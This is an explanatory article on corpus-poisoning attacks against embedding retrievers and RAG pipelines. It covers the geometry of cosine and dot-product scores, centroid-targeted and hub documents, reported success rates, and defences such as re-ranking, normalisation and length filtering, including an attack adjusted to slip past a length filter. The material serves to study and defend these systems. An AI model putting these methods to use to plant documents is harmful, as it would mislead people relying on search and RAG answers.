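# How cosine similarity rankings can be manipulated, and what re-ranking and normalisation do about it

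## How similarity search ranks documents

Similarity search finds documents by comparing vectors (ordered lists of numbers) instead of matching words. An embedding model, usually a neural network, turns each document and the query into vectors called embeddings. The system then returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Many search engines and coding assistants work this way, as do chatbots that look up sources before they answer. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can try to write it so that its embedding is close to those of chosen queries, whether or not the text answers them. Researchers call this corpus poisoning because it changes the collection, or corpus, but not the models. A document added for this purpose is called a planted document.

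According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Gerard Salton and colleagues formalised the vector space model in 1975. The model represented each document as a vector of word weights and ranked documents by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the query's. Modern systems still use the cosine but learn the vectors from data.

### From query to answer

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) includes the test question "What is the sister city of Leonessa?" The answer, the French town of Gonesse, appears in one sentence of an encyclopedia article about Leonessa.

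Before anyone asks the question, the system splits that article into passages, or chunks, because an embedding model accepts only a limited length of text and a short passage is easier to match than a whole article. It embeds each chunk and stores the vectors. When the question arrives, the retriever embeds it separately, compares its vector with the stored ones and returns the top-k, the k chunks with the highest scores. Experiments often set k to 5, 10 or 20. In a large collection, the retriever uses an approximate index, a data structure that finds most of the nearest vectors without checking every one.

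A second, slower model called a re-ranker may then reorder the candidates by reading each one together with the query. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the re-ranker keeps the best m of the k passages, and only those m go to a language model, which writes the answer from them. Using a language model to answer from retrieved passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

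To appear in the results, a new document must beat the score of the k-th best passage, called the entry score. Outsiders usually cannot see this score. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who cannot read the collection does not know the competing passages' scores, and can only maximise a document's similarity to the query.

### Cosine similarity and dot product

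Two scores dominate. For a query vector $q$ and a document vector $d$, the dot product multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results:

$$q \cdot d = q_1 d_1 + q_2 d_2 + \dots + q_n d_n$$

Cosine similarity divides this by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}, \qquad \|d\| = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}$$

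It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

Suppose a query has the vector (3, 4) and a document has the vector (4, 3). Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A second document, with the vector (1.5, 2), points in the same direction as the query but has length 2.5. Its cosine similarity to the query is 1, the maximum, but its dot product is only 12.5. Cosine similarity therefore ranks the second document above the first, while the dot product reverses the order because the first document's vector is twice as long.

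The dot product and the cosine are equal once every vector has been normalised, meaning divided by its own length so that its new length is 1. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) does this with BGE-M3, an open embedding model that produces 1,024 numbers per text. Nearly all leading retrievers now use unit vectors, according to *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025). Some retrievers that feature heavily in the attack literature do not, including Contriever, which dates from 2022.

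### What the score measures

A high score means that two texts lie close together in a space that a model learned from examples. Training usually moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of other pairs further apart. For some retrievers, the matching pairs are real questions and passages that answer them. For the original Contriever, they are segments of the same document. Neither procedure checks whether a passage is true or well sourced, and the score reflects relevance only to the extent that the training pairs did.

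Fayyaz and colleagues measured how far similarity scores depart from relevance. They built pairs of documents that differed in one controlled feature and compared the scores over 250 queries per feature. Retrievers scored a document higher when it was shorter, when the key sentence came first, when it spelled a name exactly as the query did and when it repeated that name. The researchers then combined these features in a document without the answer and compared it with one that had the answer among unrelated sentences. For a question about who published the game Assassin's Creed Unity, the first document named the game three times but didn't name a publisher. The second named Ubisoft, between sentences about a town in Nigeria. Even the best retrievers picked the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. The pairs were designed to mislead retrievers, so the figure describes a worst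 case rather than everyday search, but someone planting a document could design it in the same way.

There is also a limit that better training cannot remove. Weller and colleagues asked how many dimensions $d$ an embedding needs if every possible set of k documents out of n is to be the top-k for some query, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$ between the last document inside and the first one outside. Each set needs its own query vector, those vectors have to keep a minimum distance from one another, and only so many fit on a sphere. This gives

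$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

For a million documents, k = 100 and a score gap of 0.2, the bound is 425 dimensions. For k = 1,000 it is 3,296, while the largest embeddings that researchers use have about 4,096. When researchers optimised small sets of vectors directly, without modelling language, the vectors needed several times more dimensions than the bound. No real collection has to serve every combination of documents, so a given system may never hit the limit. But the limit does mean that one vector per document cannot express every notion of relevance a user might have.

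### Who can plant documents, and what they know

To plant text, an attacker needs write access to something the system will index, and many people have such access. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Wikipedia editors, website publishers and company insiders, and cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2025) adds Reddit comments, open-source documentation and customer-service records as places where text could be planted. Sellers write the listings that a shop's search covers, and users upload files to shared workspaces. If an assistant searches a mailbox, an attacker can plant text by sending an email to it.

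Attackers' knowledge of the embedding model varies more. In the white-box setting they have its weights, which is often a realistic assumption. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of one small public model, MiniLM, by February 2025, and seven of the ten top-ranked retrievers at the time were open. Other attackers can only send the model text and get vectors back. This has turned out to be enough, so keeping the weights secret protects little if anyone can buy access to the model. Using outputs alone, Chang and colleagues planted a single text per target query and got it retrieved almost every time across 11 test collections and eight embedding models, some of them proprietary. *TROPT* (2026) reports a similar result for a whole topic. Ten passages in a collection of eight million, again tuned through a provider's interface, reached the top results for most queries about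 Harry Potter.

An attacker who has access only to a model other than the target is much less likely to succeed. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports a test in which documents tuned against one of eight retrievers were added unchanged to the collections of the others. For every pair of models, these documents reached the top 20 for fewer than 1% of queries. The test did not include attackers who first train an imitation of the target, so their success rate could be higher. Papers also use "black-box" for different levels of access. Chang and colleagues let the attacker query the embedding model, while Zou and colleagues do not.

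The attacker's knowledge of the queries matters as much. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels: the attacker knows the exact queries, knows only their topic and has a sample of them, or wants to target queries of every kind and has only a broad sample. They consider the middle case the realistic one, because someone who spreads a rumour about a public figure cares about searches for that figure, however people phrase them. Knowing only part of a single query can also help an attacker considerably. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, took 162 long queries from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and gave the planted documents a few random words from each. Their ranking combined keyword search with an older vector method. With two words, about a fifth of the usable ones, at least one of five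 planted documents reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries, and with four words this rose to 89.5%.

### Entering the top-k

Most earlier attacks on search made small edits to a document to change its ranking for one or a few queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed that a few planted passages could rank highly for queries the attackers had never seen. Using the retriever's weights and a set of training queries, they adjusted short passages until their average similarity to those queries was high, then added them to collections of millions of passages and tested held-out queries. Against Contriever, one passage entered the top 20 for 84.2% of unseen questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. With 50 passages, the figure rose to 99.4%. DPR, a retriever trained on questions from the same set,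 was much more resistant, at 0% and 18.8%. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half the questions for every retriever tested. Fifty passages made from Natural Questions were also retrieved for 94.1% of queries in a financial collection, even though the subject was different.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* repeated the test in 2026 with 50 planted documents. Contriever's figures were again 89% to 99%, but those of the seven other retrievers ranged from 0% to 55%, depending on the model and the collection.

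All these percentages are appearance rates, the share of test queries for which at least one planted document enters the top-k. With $Q$ the test queries and $P$ the planted documents,

$$\text{appearance rate} = \frac{\text{number of } q \in Q \text{ with } \mathrm{top}_k(q) \cap P \neq \varnothing}{|Q|}$$

The measure goes by several names, and one of them also stands for something else entirely:

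| Name in the paper | Where | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack success rate | Zhong and colleagues | A planted document enters the top-k |
| appeared@k | Ben-Tov and Sharif | The same |
| Target exposure@10 | Sung and colleagues | A document planted for that very query enters the top 10 |
| Attack success rate | Zou and colleagues, Nie and colleagues | The final answer is the one the attacker chose |

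The rates at which planted documents reach the top k results are comparable only at the same k, since the top 20 is easier to enter than the top 5. They also depend on whether documents planted for other queries count. Sung and colleagues planted five documents for each of 323 medical queries in one collection. With the older vector method, a query's own planted documents reached its top ten in 80.5% of cases, and documents planted for any query did so in 96.6%. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports only the second kind of rate, which counts documents planted for any query.

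### Surviving re-ranking and changing the answer

A planted document can reach the top-k without changing what the user reads. Zou and colleagues separate a retrieval condition, that the planted text reaches the language model, from a generation condition, that the model then gives the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, passages made by the 2023 method filled about 99% of the top five places but produced the attacker's answer for only 1% of questions. These passages were close to gibberish and contained nothing for a model to repeat. Passages written to meet both conditions produced the attacker's answer for 97% of questions.

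The re-ranker, if there is one, comes between the two conditions. Nie and colleagues ran the version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever through two pipelines, with GPT-4o writing the answers. The attack changed 88.2% of answers on Natural Questions with a retriever alone, but only 13.3% with chunking and a re-ranker. Passages designed with chunking and re-ranking in mind changed about 92% of answers in both pipelines. Because the comparison adds chunking and re-ranking together and counts only final answers, we don't know how much each contributed to the drop. Measuring survival through re-ranking alone would mean counting the planted passages among the m that the re-ranker keeps.

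Relevant documents often stay in the results alongside planted text. When Sung and colleagues planted five documents per query, at least one planted document reached the top ten for every SciFact query, but 54.7% of the queries still had a relevant document there. The researchers did not test how a language model responds to such a mixture.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how the answers are scored. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts, and scored the same undefended answers in two ways. The attacker's phrase appeared in 60 answers, but a second language model rated only 35 as endorsing the claim and 9 as uncertain. Phrase matching also counts answers that mention a claim in order to reject it. Zou and colleagues had found phrase matching to be within a few points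 of human readers' judgements, but they planted five passages per question in a system that retrieved five, so the model probably had little text that contradicted the claim. Some answers contain the attacker's claim even without planted passages, so *ToxicRAG* counts a success only where the answer from the clean collection did not already adopt it.

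## What a document needs to reach the top of a ranking

For vectors of length 1, a new document $d$ enters the top-k for a query $q$ when

$$q \cdot d > s_k(q)$$

Here $s_k(q)$ is the entry score for query $q$, which is higher when the collection has more documents close to the query. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) report a value of about 0.68 for the top ten, using the embedding model BGE-large and 100,000 passages, mostly about finance and medicine. The calculations below use that figure as a benchmark, although it would be different for another model or collection.

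### One known query

A document whose vector equals the query's has the highest possible cosine. Copying the query's wording comes close without any optimisation. The copy may fall slightly short because some systems embed queries and documents differently. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, for example, Pathak and Sharma (2026) put an instruction before each query but not before the documents.

A planted document usually has to carry a message as well as match the query, and the extra words pull its vector away from the query. The vector can be up to 47 degrees from the query and still beat the benchmark cosine of 0.68. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, ten vectors with a cosine of about 0.98 to the target query took all of its top ten places, and when there were fewer vectors, each took one place. The score needed to enter the top ten depends only on the documents near the query, so the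 same ten vectors would still be enough if the collection grew elsewhere.

### Many queries at once

Suppose someone wants one document to rank for $n$ queries with the unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_n$. Its average cosine to them is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot d = c \cdot d, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

The vector $c$ is the centroid of the queries. Since $d$ has length 1, $c \cdot d = \|c\|\cos(c,d)$, which is largest when $d$ points in the same direction as $c$. The unit vector with the highest average cosine is therefore the normalised centroid, $c/\|c\|$, and its average cosine is $\|c\|$.

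To find that length, multiply the centroid by itself. This produces $n^2$ products of the form $q_i \cdot q_j$, divided by $n^2$. In $n$ of them a query meets itself, which gives 1. The other $n(n-1)$ have an average of $r$, the mean cosine between different queries. So

$$\|c\|^2 = \frac{n + n(n-1)r}{n^2}, \qquad \|c\| = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) r}$$

The highest average cosine similarity a document can have with a set of queries depends on the number of queries and on r, the mean cosine between pairs of them. It is 0.82 for five queries on one topic with r = 0.6, and 0.32 for ten unrelated queries with r = 0. As the number of queries grows, it approaches $\sqrt{r}$. Pathak and Sharma measured a mean cosine of 0.416 between queries embedded with BGE-large, which gives a limit of 0.645.

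A document enters or misses the top-k separately for each query, so its average cosine doesn't show how many queries it reaches. Compared with an entry score of 0.68, the averages suggest that a single document could reach the five related queries but not the ten unrelated ones, and that it would fall just short for the full set of BGE-large queries. But an average of 0.645 could come from a cosine of 0.645 to every query, which would beat 0.68 for none of them, or from 0.90 for half the queries and 0.39 for the rest, which would beat it for half. Entry scores also vary by query, so a cosine of 0.6 may be enough for a query that few documents match.

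The vector with the highest average similarity to a set of queries doesn't always reach the most queries. Suppose two queries have the vector (1, 0), a third has (0, 1), and a document must score above 0.68 to reach a query. The normalised centroid, (0.89, 0.45), reaches only the two identical queries. The vector (0.71, 0.71) has a lower average but reaches all three. Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that the centroid may not be the best target. They use it because it requires no knowledge of the collection, and they found that documents closer to it reached more queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) also target the centroid, using images and audio, in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*.

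### Queries outside the sample

An attacker usually has a sample of queries and wants to rank for others like them. Let $u$ be the direction of the sample's centroid. Suppose that the document has a cosine of $a$ to $u$ and a new query has a cosine of $b$. Each vector then splits into a part along $u$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$d = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;e, \qquad q = b\,u + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;f$$

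The remainders point in the directions $e$ and $f$, both of length 1. Multiplying the two vectors gives

$$q \cdot d = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\, e \cdot f$$

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.85, the right-hand side is about 0.81 + 0.16 $(e \cdot f)$. Since $e \cdot f$ lies between −1 and 1, the cosine between document and query is between 0.64 and 0.97. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived these limits and showed that they are tight. The cosine is usually close to 0.81, because unrelated remainders are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. If the document and the query share a narrower subject, their remainders may align, which raises the score. The minimum of 0.64 would not beat the benchmark, so the attacker depends on the score being near its usual value.

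A document at the normalised centroid of a sample of queries has a cosine of $r/\|c\|$ to a new query, where $r$ is the new query's mean cosine to the sampled queries and $c$ is their centroid before normalisation. For the five related queries this is 0.6/0.82, or 0.73, compared with 0.82 on the sample. For the ten unrelated queries it is 0, so a document that fits them gains nothing on new queries. With 100 queries and $r = 0.416$, the average is 0.65 on the sample and 0.64 on new queries, and a larger sample would hardly help. This is one reason attacks can work from small samples. Zhang and colleagues used 100 random queries to build hubs that ranked for thousands of others.

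### How crowded the embeddings are

All these results depend on $r$, and whether a given $r$ is high depends on how it compares with the cosines between random directions. For two random unit vectors in a space with $D$ dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that one axis lies along the first vector. The cosine is then the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second vector's $D$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/D$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$. For 1,024 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and almost all random pairs have cosines between −0.1 and 0.1.

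Embeddings of real texts are often crowded into a narrow range of directions. This is called anisotropy, and the mean cosine between random pairs measures it. *Coverage Is Not Containment* reports mean cosines between queries ranging from 0.061 for MiniLM to 0.740 for E5-large. Some of the similarity comes from the queries' shared subjects, but the differences come from the models, because every model embedded the same queries.

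Anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions, makes raw cosines hard to interpret because it raises the scores of planted documents and their competitors together. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured the average cosine between a set of search queries and unrelated toxic statements. It was 0.69 with a version of E5 and 0.02 with MiniLM, yet the statements never entered the top ten with either model. A cosine therefore means little without the score needed to enter the top ten with the same model.

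Crowding also means that moving a document towards one topic tends to move it towards the others. *When Global Gating Is Enough* divides a collection into topics and compares the centroid of each topic's queries with the centroid of all queries. The mean cosine between them ranged from 0.47 to 0.96 across five models. Pathak and Sharma searched for a vector that ranked for much of one topic but for few queries overall, and found none.

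### Natural hubs

Some documents, called hubs, match unusually many queries although nobody designed them to. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) explained where hubs come from in *Hubs in Space*. For each item $x$, they counted how many other items had $x$ among their k nearest neighbours. They called this count the k-occurrence of $x$, or $N_k(x)$. Every item has exactly k nearest neighbours, so the counts always average k, but a few items can have counts far above k.

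Skewness measures how lopsided the counts are:

$$S_{N_k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(N_k - \mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3}$$

$\mu$ is the mean of the counts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A value of 0 means no skew, and a large positive value means that a few items have very high counts. The researchers drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and, using Euclidean distance and k = 5, found a skewness of 0.118 in three dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100.

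Some points appear in many neighbour lists because they lie near the mean of the data. In any number of dimensions, such a point is closer to the other points, on average, than a typical point is. In high dimensions, most points lie at a similar distance from the mean, but some are slightly closer. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, the advantage of these closer points grows with the number of dimensions. As it grows, they appear in more neighbour lists.

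Real data behave similarly, but skewness correlates more strongly with intrinsic dimensionality, the number of dimensions that the data effectively use, than with the total number of dimensions. Across 50 data sets, the rank correlations were 0.80 and 0.62 respectively. Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centre of a cluster. In a collection of about 2,000 newsgroup posts compared by cosine, a post's count had a rank correlation of −0.70 with its distance from the nearest cluster centre and −0.42 with its distance from the overall mean.

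Using the cosine doesn't prevent hubs in general. It did in one artificial case in *Hubs in Space*, where the points were spread evenly around the origin and no direction was more central than any other. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports the same effect for random normal data. Dividing the vectors by their lengths reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37 in the highest-dimensional test. Anisotropic embeddings, by contrast, do have a central direction. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, show what follows for a stored unit vector $x$ and the centroid $c$ of all stored vectors:

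$$\text{average cosine of } x \text{ to the collection} = \|c\| \cos(x, c)$$

The centroid calculation used above for queries also applies to documents. The documents whose vectors point closest to the central direction have the highest average similarity to everything else.

### Counting hubs in a search system

The relevant count in a search system is how often a document appears in query results, not how often it is the neighbour of another document. An operator can run a sample of $M$ queries and count the top-k lists that contain each document. In a collection of $N$ documents, the average count is $kM/N$, which is often less than one. *When Global Gating Is Enough* uses 5,571 sample vectors, most of them real queries, with k = 10 and 100,000 documents. The average is 0.56, so many documents appear in no list. The paper's natural hubs, the 1% of documents that queries retrieved most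 often, had a median of about six appearances. Even a modest count can therefore be unusual, and a small sample of queries will miss many hubs.

Several numbers summarise the distribution. Skewness is the most common, according to *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024). *GICDM* (2026) describes two others, which are easier to interpret. One is how many times more often the top 1% of items appear than the average item. The other is the share of antihubs, items that appear in no list. These summaries can show that a collection has become more uneven, but an operator also needs a list of the documents with the highest counts to identify those responsible.

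The total number of places is fixed, so every place a hub takes is lost to another document. Some relevant documents are hard to find even without a planted competitor. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) took pairs of Wikipedia entries linked by a known relation, such as a church and its architectural style. They used one entry as the query and ranked the other among 799 unrelated entries. On average, Contriever placed the related entry in the top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Across eight retrievers, the position of an entry's vector predicted how often searches would find it, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78. When the relevant documents are far from a query, a planted document can probably reach the top results with a lower score.

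### Why planted hubs are stronger

A natural hub is an ordinary document that happens to lie nearer the centre than most others, though rarely very near it. Li and colleagues measured the distances between stored vectors and their centroid and found the region around the centroid almost empty, both overall and within individual clusters. An attacker can therefore plant a document near the centre, where hardly any real documents lie.

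A document at the centre of the collection has a limited advantage. The vectors' average cosine to the central direction is $\|c\|$, and their average cosine to each other is about $\|c\|^2$. The gap, $\|c\|(1-\|c\|)$, cannot exceed 0.25, and Li and colleagues measured 0.23 or 0.24 for three models. But a planted document has to beat the best k documents, not the average one, and a larger collection is more likely to contain some that are closer to the query. In Li and colleagues' tests, the centre of the whole collection was the nearest neighbour of most vectors when the collection was small, but lost this advantage as the collection grew. Measured by cosine, the centres of clusters of about 100 vectors remained the nearest neighbours of more than 74% of vectors at every collection size up to 100,000.

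Li and colleagues then added new vectors equal to 1% of the collection. These filled about 30% of the top ten places when placed around the overall centre. When spread over more than 3,000 cluster centres, they filled between 30% and 77% in exact searches, depending on the model and the collection. The researchers wrote the vectors straight into the database without finding texts that would produce them, so the result applies most directly to someone who can supply ready-made embeddings, for example by publishing a data set that others download.

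An attacker can also aim a planted hub at queries, which often lie in a different region from the documents. Li and colleagues tested this with cluster centres calculated from public query sets, without looking at the target database. These vectors took more than 30% of the top ten places in 10 of 14 collections. In six of those 10, they did better than vectors built from the database. In the four collections where the attack was weak, queries and documents lay close together, so real documents already occupied much of the space near the queries.

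A planted item can rank first for far more queries than any natural hub. Zhang and colleagues searched 5,000 images with 25,000 captions, so the average image ranked first for five captions. The most frequent natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, while one planted image ranked first for more than 21,000.

A hub planted for a narrow topic may not stand out in this way. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma set a threshold on the count that flagged about 1% of ordinary documents. In the main test, it flagged all the planted hubs but also 86% of the natural ones, so the count alone could not separate the two. The threshold flagged only 1.1% of definitions and overviews, about the same as for random documents, so general subject matter does not explain why it flagged so many natural hubs.

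### How many documents it takes

The centroid's length also limits how many queries one document can reach. If a document's cosine with every query in a group exceeds 0.68, its average cosine does too, so the group's centroid must be longer than 0.68. For queries at right angles, this allows groups of only two, because the centroid of three has a length of 0.58. If every pair of queries has a cosine of 0.416, it allows groups of about a dozen. One document can cover a group of any size only if the mean cosine between the queries is at least 0.68², or 0.46.

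A single document can rank highly for one query, and k documents can fill its top k results. Queries about one topic tend to have a high mean cosine similarity to each other, so a few documents can cover most of them. Covering queries of every kind takes many documents, each aimed at its own group of queries. If every pair of queries had a cosine similarity of 0.416, covering 10,000 queries would take more than 800 documents. Real queries need fewer documents because they form clusters of similar questions.

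Ben-Tov and Sharif show that finding the best set of documents for a fixed budget is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Ordinary clustering of the queries worked well enough in their tests. As the geometry implies, their text passages were less successful when they targeted a wider range of queries. One passage always ranked first for a single known query, and ten per topic reached more than half of that topic's unseen queries on six of nine models. A hundred passages aimed at all queries reached only 5% to 20% of them on most models.

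### Finding a text near the wanted vector

Someone who plants a document normally chooses its text and can't set its embedding directly, and there may be no text whose embedding equals the normalised centroid. If the document's cosine to the centroid is $a$, its average cosine to the queries is $a\|c\|$ instead of $\|c\|$. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, text that Pathak and Sharma optimised to approximate the ideal vector had a mean cosine of 0.864 to it.

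A loss of that size would reduce the best average for the five related queries from 0.82 to 0.71, which is still above 0.68. For the full set of BGE-large queries, it would reduce the average from 0.645 to 0.56. It would also raise the mean cosine that one document needs to cover a group of any size, from 0.46 to 0.62. The need for real text therefore matters most for broad attacks, where the margin is already small or negative.

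A document that targets a single query has more room to fall short of a perfect match. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, optimised text reached an average cosine of only 0.77 to its target query but still beat the entry score for 92% of targets. That text was not fluent, but ordinary sentences did at least as well. Ten documents that combined the query's own terms with a false claim filled all ten places. Attackers can control the vector more finely with images and audio than with text, because they can make many tiny changes to the pixels or the sound instead of replacing words.

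## Choosing the similarity score and the embedding model

The calculations so far assumed that every vector has length 1. The dot product uses vectors at the lengths the model gives them, so an attacker can raise a document's score through its vector's length as well as its direction. Normalising the document vectors removes the effect of length, but a planted document's vector can still point towards those of the queries it targets.

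### What a longer vector gains

The dot product is the cosine multiplied by both vectors' lengths. The query's length multiplies every document's score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The document's length does. If a document's vector becomes $t$ times as long and keeps its direction, its score becomes $t\,(q \cdot d)$. That is higher for every query to which it has a positive cosine, and lower for every query to which its cosine is negative. For a positive cosine, the document enters the top-k when

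$$\|d\| > \frac{s_k(q)}{\|q\|\cos(q,d)}$$

Any positive cosine is therefore enough if the vector is long enough.

Suppose that queries and genuine documents have length 1 and the entry score is 0.68. A document in the best direction for ten unrelated queries has a cosine of only 0.32 with each of them, but at length 2.2 its dot product with each is 0.70, which is above the entry score. For one document to cover a group of queries of any size, the mean cosine between the queries must be at least 0.46 if the document has length 1, but only (0.68/2)², or 0.12, if it has length 2.

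Cosine similarity divides by vector length, so systems that use it are already protected against manipulation of vector length. Normalising the vectors again adds nothing. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) confirmed this in a check. Switching to Euclidean distance doesn't help either. For unit vectors, $\|q-d\|^2 = 2 - 2\,q \cdot d$, so the nearest document is also the one with the highest cosine.

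### How nine retrievers compare

Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked four retrievers that use the dot product and five that use the cosine. Each planted passage began with a statement the attacker wanted to promote, followed by about 100 optimised tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows how often planted passages appeared in the top ten results for unseen queries in MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. Search quality is given as nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top.

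| Retriever | Score | Search quality | 1 passage, one topic | 10 passages, one topic | 100 passages, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 20.6 | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 40.7 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 38.8 | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 40.7 | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 41.8 | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
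| E5 | Cosine | 41.8 | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 41.2 | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 36.5 | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 39.7 | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product models are more vulnerable than cosine models. With ten passages per topic, the average is 79% for the dot-product models and 52% for the cosine models. Much of that gap comes from Contriever and Contriever-MS, a version further trained on MS MARCO. Without them, the dot-product average is 58%, and both remaining dot-product models do better than Arctic and E5.

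The two MPNet models allow a closer comparison because they share an architecture and size. The dot-product version was about twice as vulnerable as the other to ten passages and five times as vulnerable to one. The models also differ in how they combine token vectors into one vector per text, so the score may not explain the whole difference.

Retrievers that use the dot product differ widely in how easily they can be manipulated. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues with a faster method. When they planted 50 passages in Natural Questions, planted passages appeared in the top 20 for 99.4% of queries with Contriever, 43.4% with ANCE and 12.0% with a version of DPR. They also reran the original code against Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever with further training,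 and a single passage reached 48.4% of queries. The 2023 paper had reported 0.5%, which Li and colleagues suspect is a typing error. The further training therefore protected Contriever much less than the published figure suggested.

In one attack, the planted passage scored high partly because its vector was long. For the query "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name", the dot product under Contriever-MS was 4.29 for the planted passage, 1.97 for the best genuine passage and 2.36 for the query with itself. With cosine similarity, no document can score higher than the query does with itself. The query vector's length is the square root of 2.36, or about 1.54. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the planted vector's length must be at least 4.29/1.54, or about 2.8. Among genuine passages, a length of 2 is already near the maximum.

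An attacker normally controls the text and not the vector, so the model limits how long a planted vector can be. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why some models allow much longer vectors than others. For ANCE, the reason may be its last step, layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each vector to a common spread and so lets the vectors differ little in length. Optimising a passage for a single query raised its average score from 698 to 719 with ANCE, a gain of 3%, and from 0.46 to 3.45 with Contriever.

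### Filtering by length

An operator who keeps the dot product can reject documents whose vectors are unusually long. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on Contriever-MS. They set the limit at the length of the longest vector among the genuine passages, so the filter rejected none of those, and it removed the planted passages.

The researchers then changed the attack to penalise vector length as well as reward similarity. The new passages had much shorter vectors, and ten per topic reached 9.6% of unseen queries despite the filter, compared with 99.9% without it. The researchers expect that an attacker could exceed 9.6% by finding a better balance between length and similarity.

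The filter also doesn't prevent an attack on a single query. A vector of length 2 that points exactly at the Hopalong Cassidy query would score 3.07, well above the best genuine passage's 1.97. Normalisation removes the remaining advantage from vector length, without a limit that the operator must update as the collection changes.

### Whether the cosines mean anything

Normalising the vectors of a dot-product retriever also changes how it ranks genuine documents, sometimes for the worse. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that some training methods determine the dot products but leave the cosines arbitrary.

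Their proof concerns linear matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use. It starts from a table $X$ that records which users chose which items, and approximates the table by $XAB^\top$. The rows of $XA$ are the user vectors, the rows of $B$ are the item vectors, and their dot products are the predictions. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties:

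$$\lambda\|AB^\top\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\left(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right)$$

The first penalty depends only on the product $AB^\top$. Multiplying each column of $A$ by some number and dividing the same column of $B$ by that number leaves this product unchanged. This rescaling changes the cosines but not the predictions or the penalty, so training does not determine which of these solutions it produces.

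Rescaling query and document embeddings can reverse a cosine ranking while leaving the dot products unchanged. For example, the query (1, 1) has dot products of 2 and 3 with the documents (2, 0) and (1, 2). If we double the query's first number and halve each document's first number, the query becomes (2, 1) and the documents become (1, 0) and (0.5, 2). The dot products are still 2 and 3, but the cosines change from 0.71 and 0.95 to 0.89 and 0.65, so the first document now ranks above the second.

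In one extreme case, with as many dimensions as items, a permitted rescaling made the cosine between every pair of different items zero. In a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, different rescalings produced very different patterns of item similarity from the same data.

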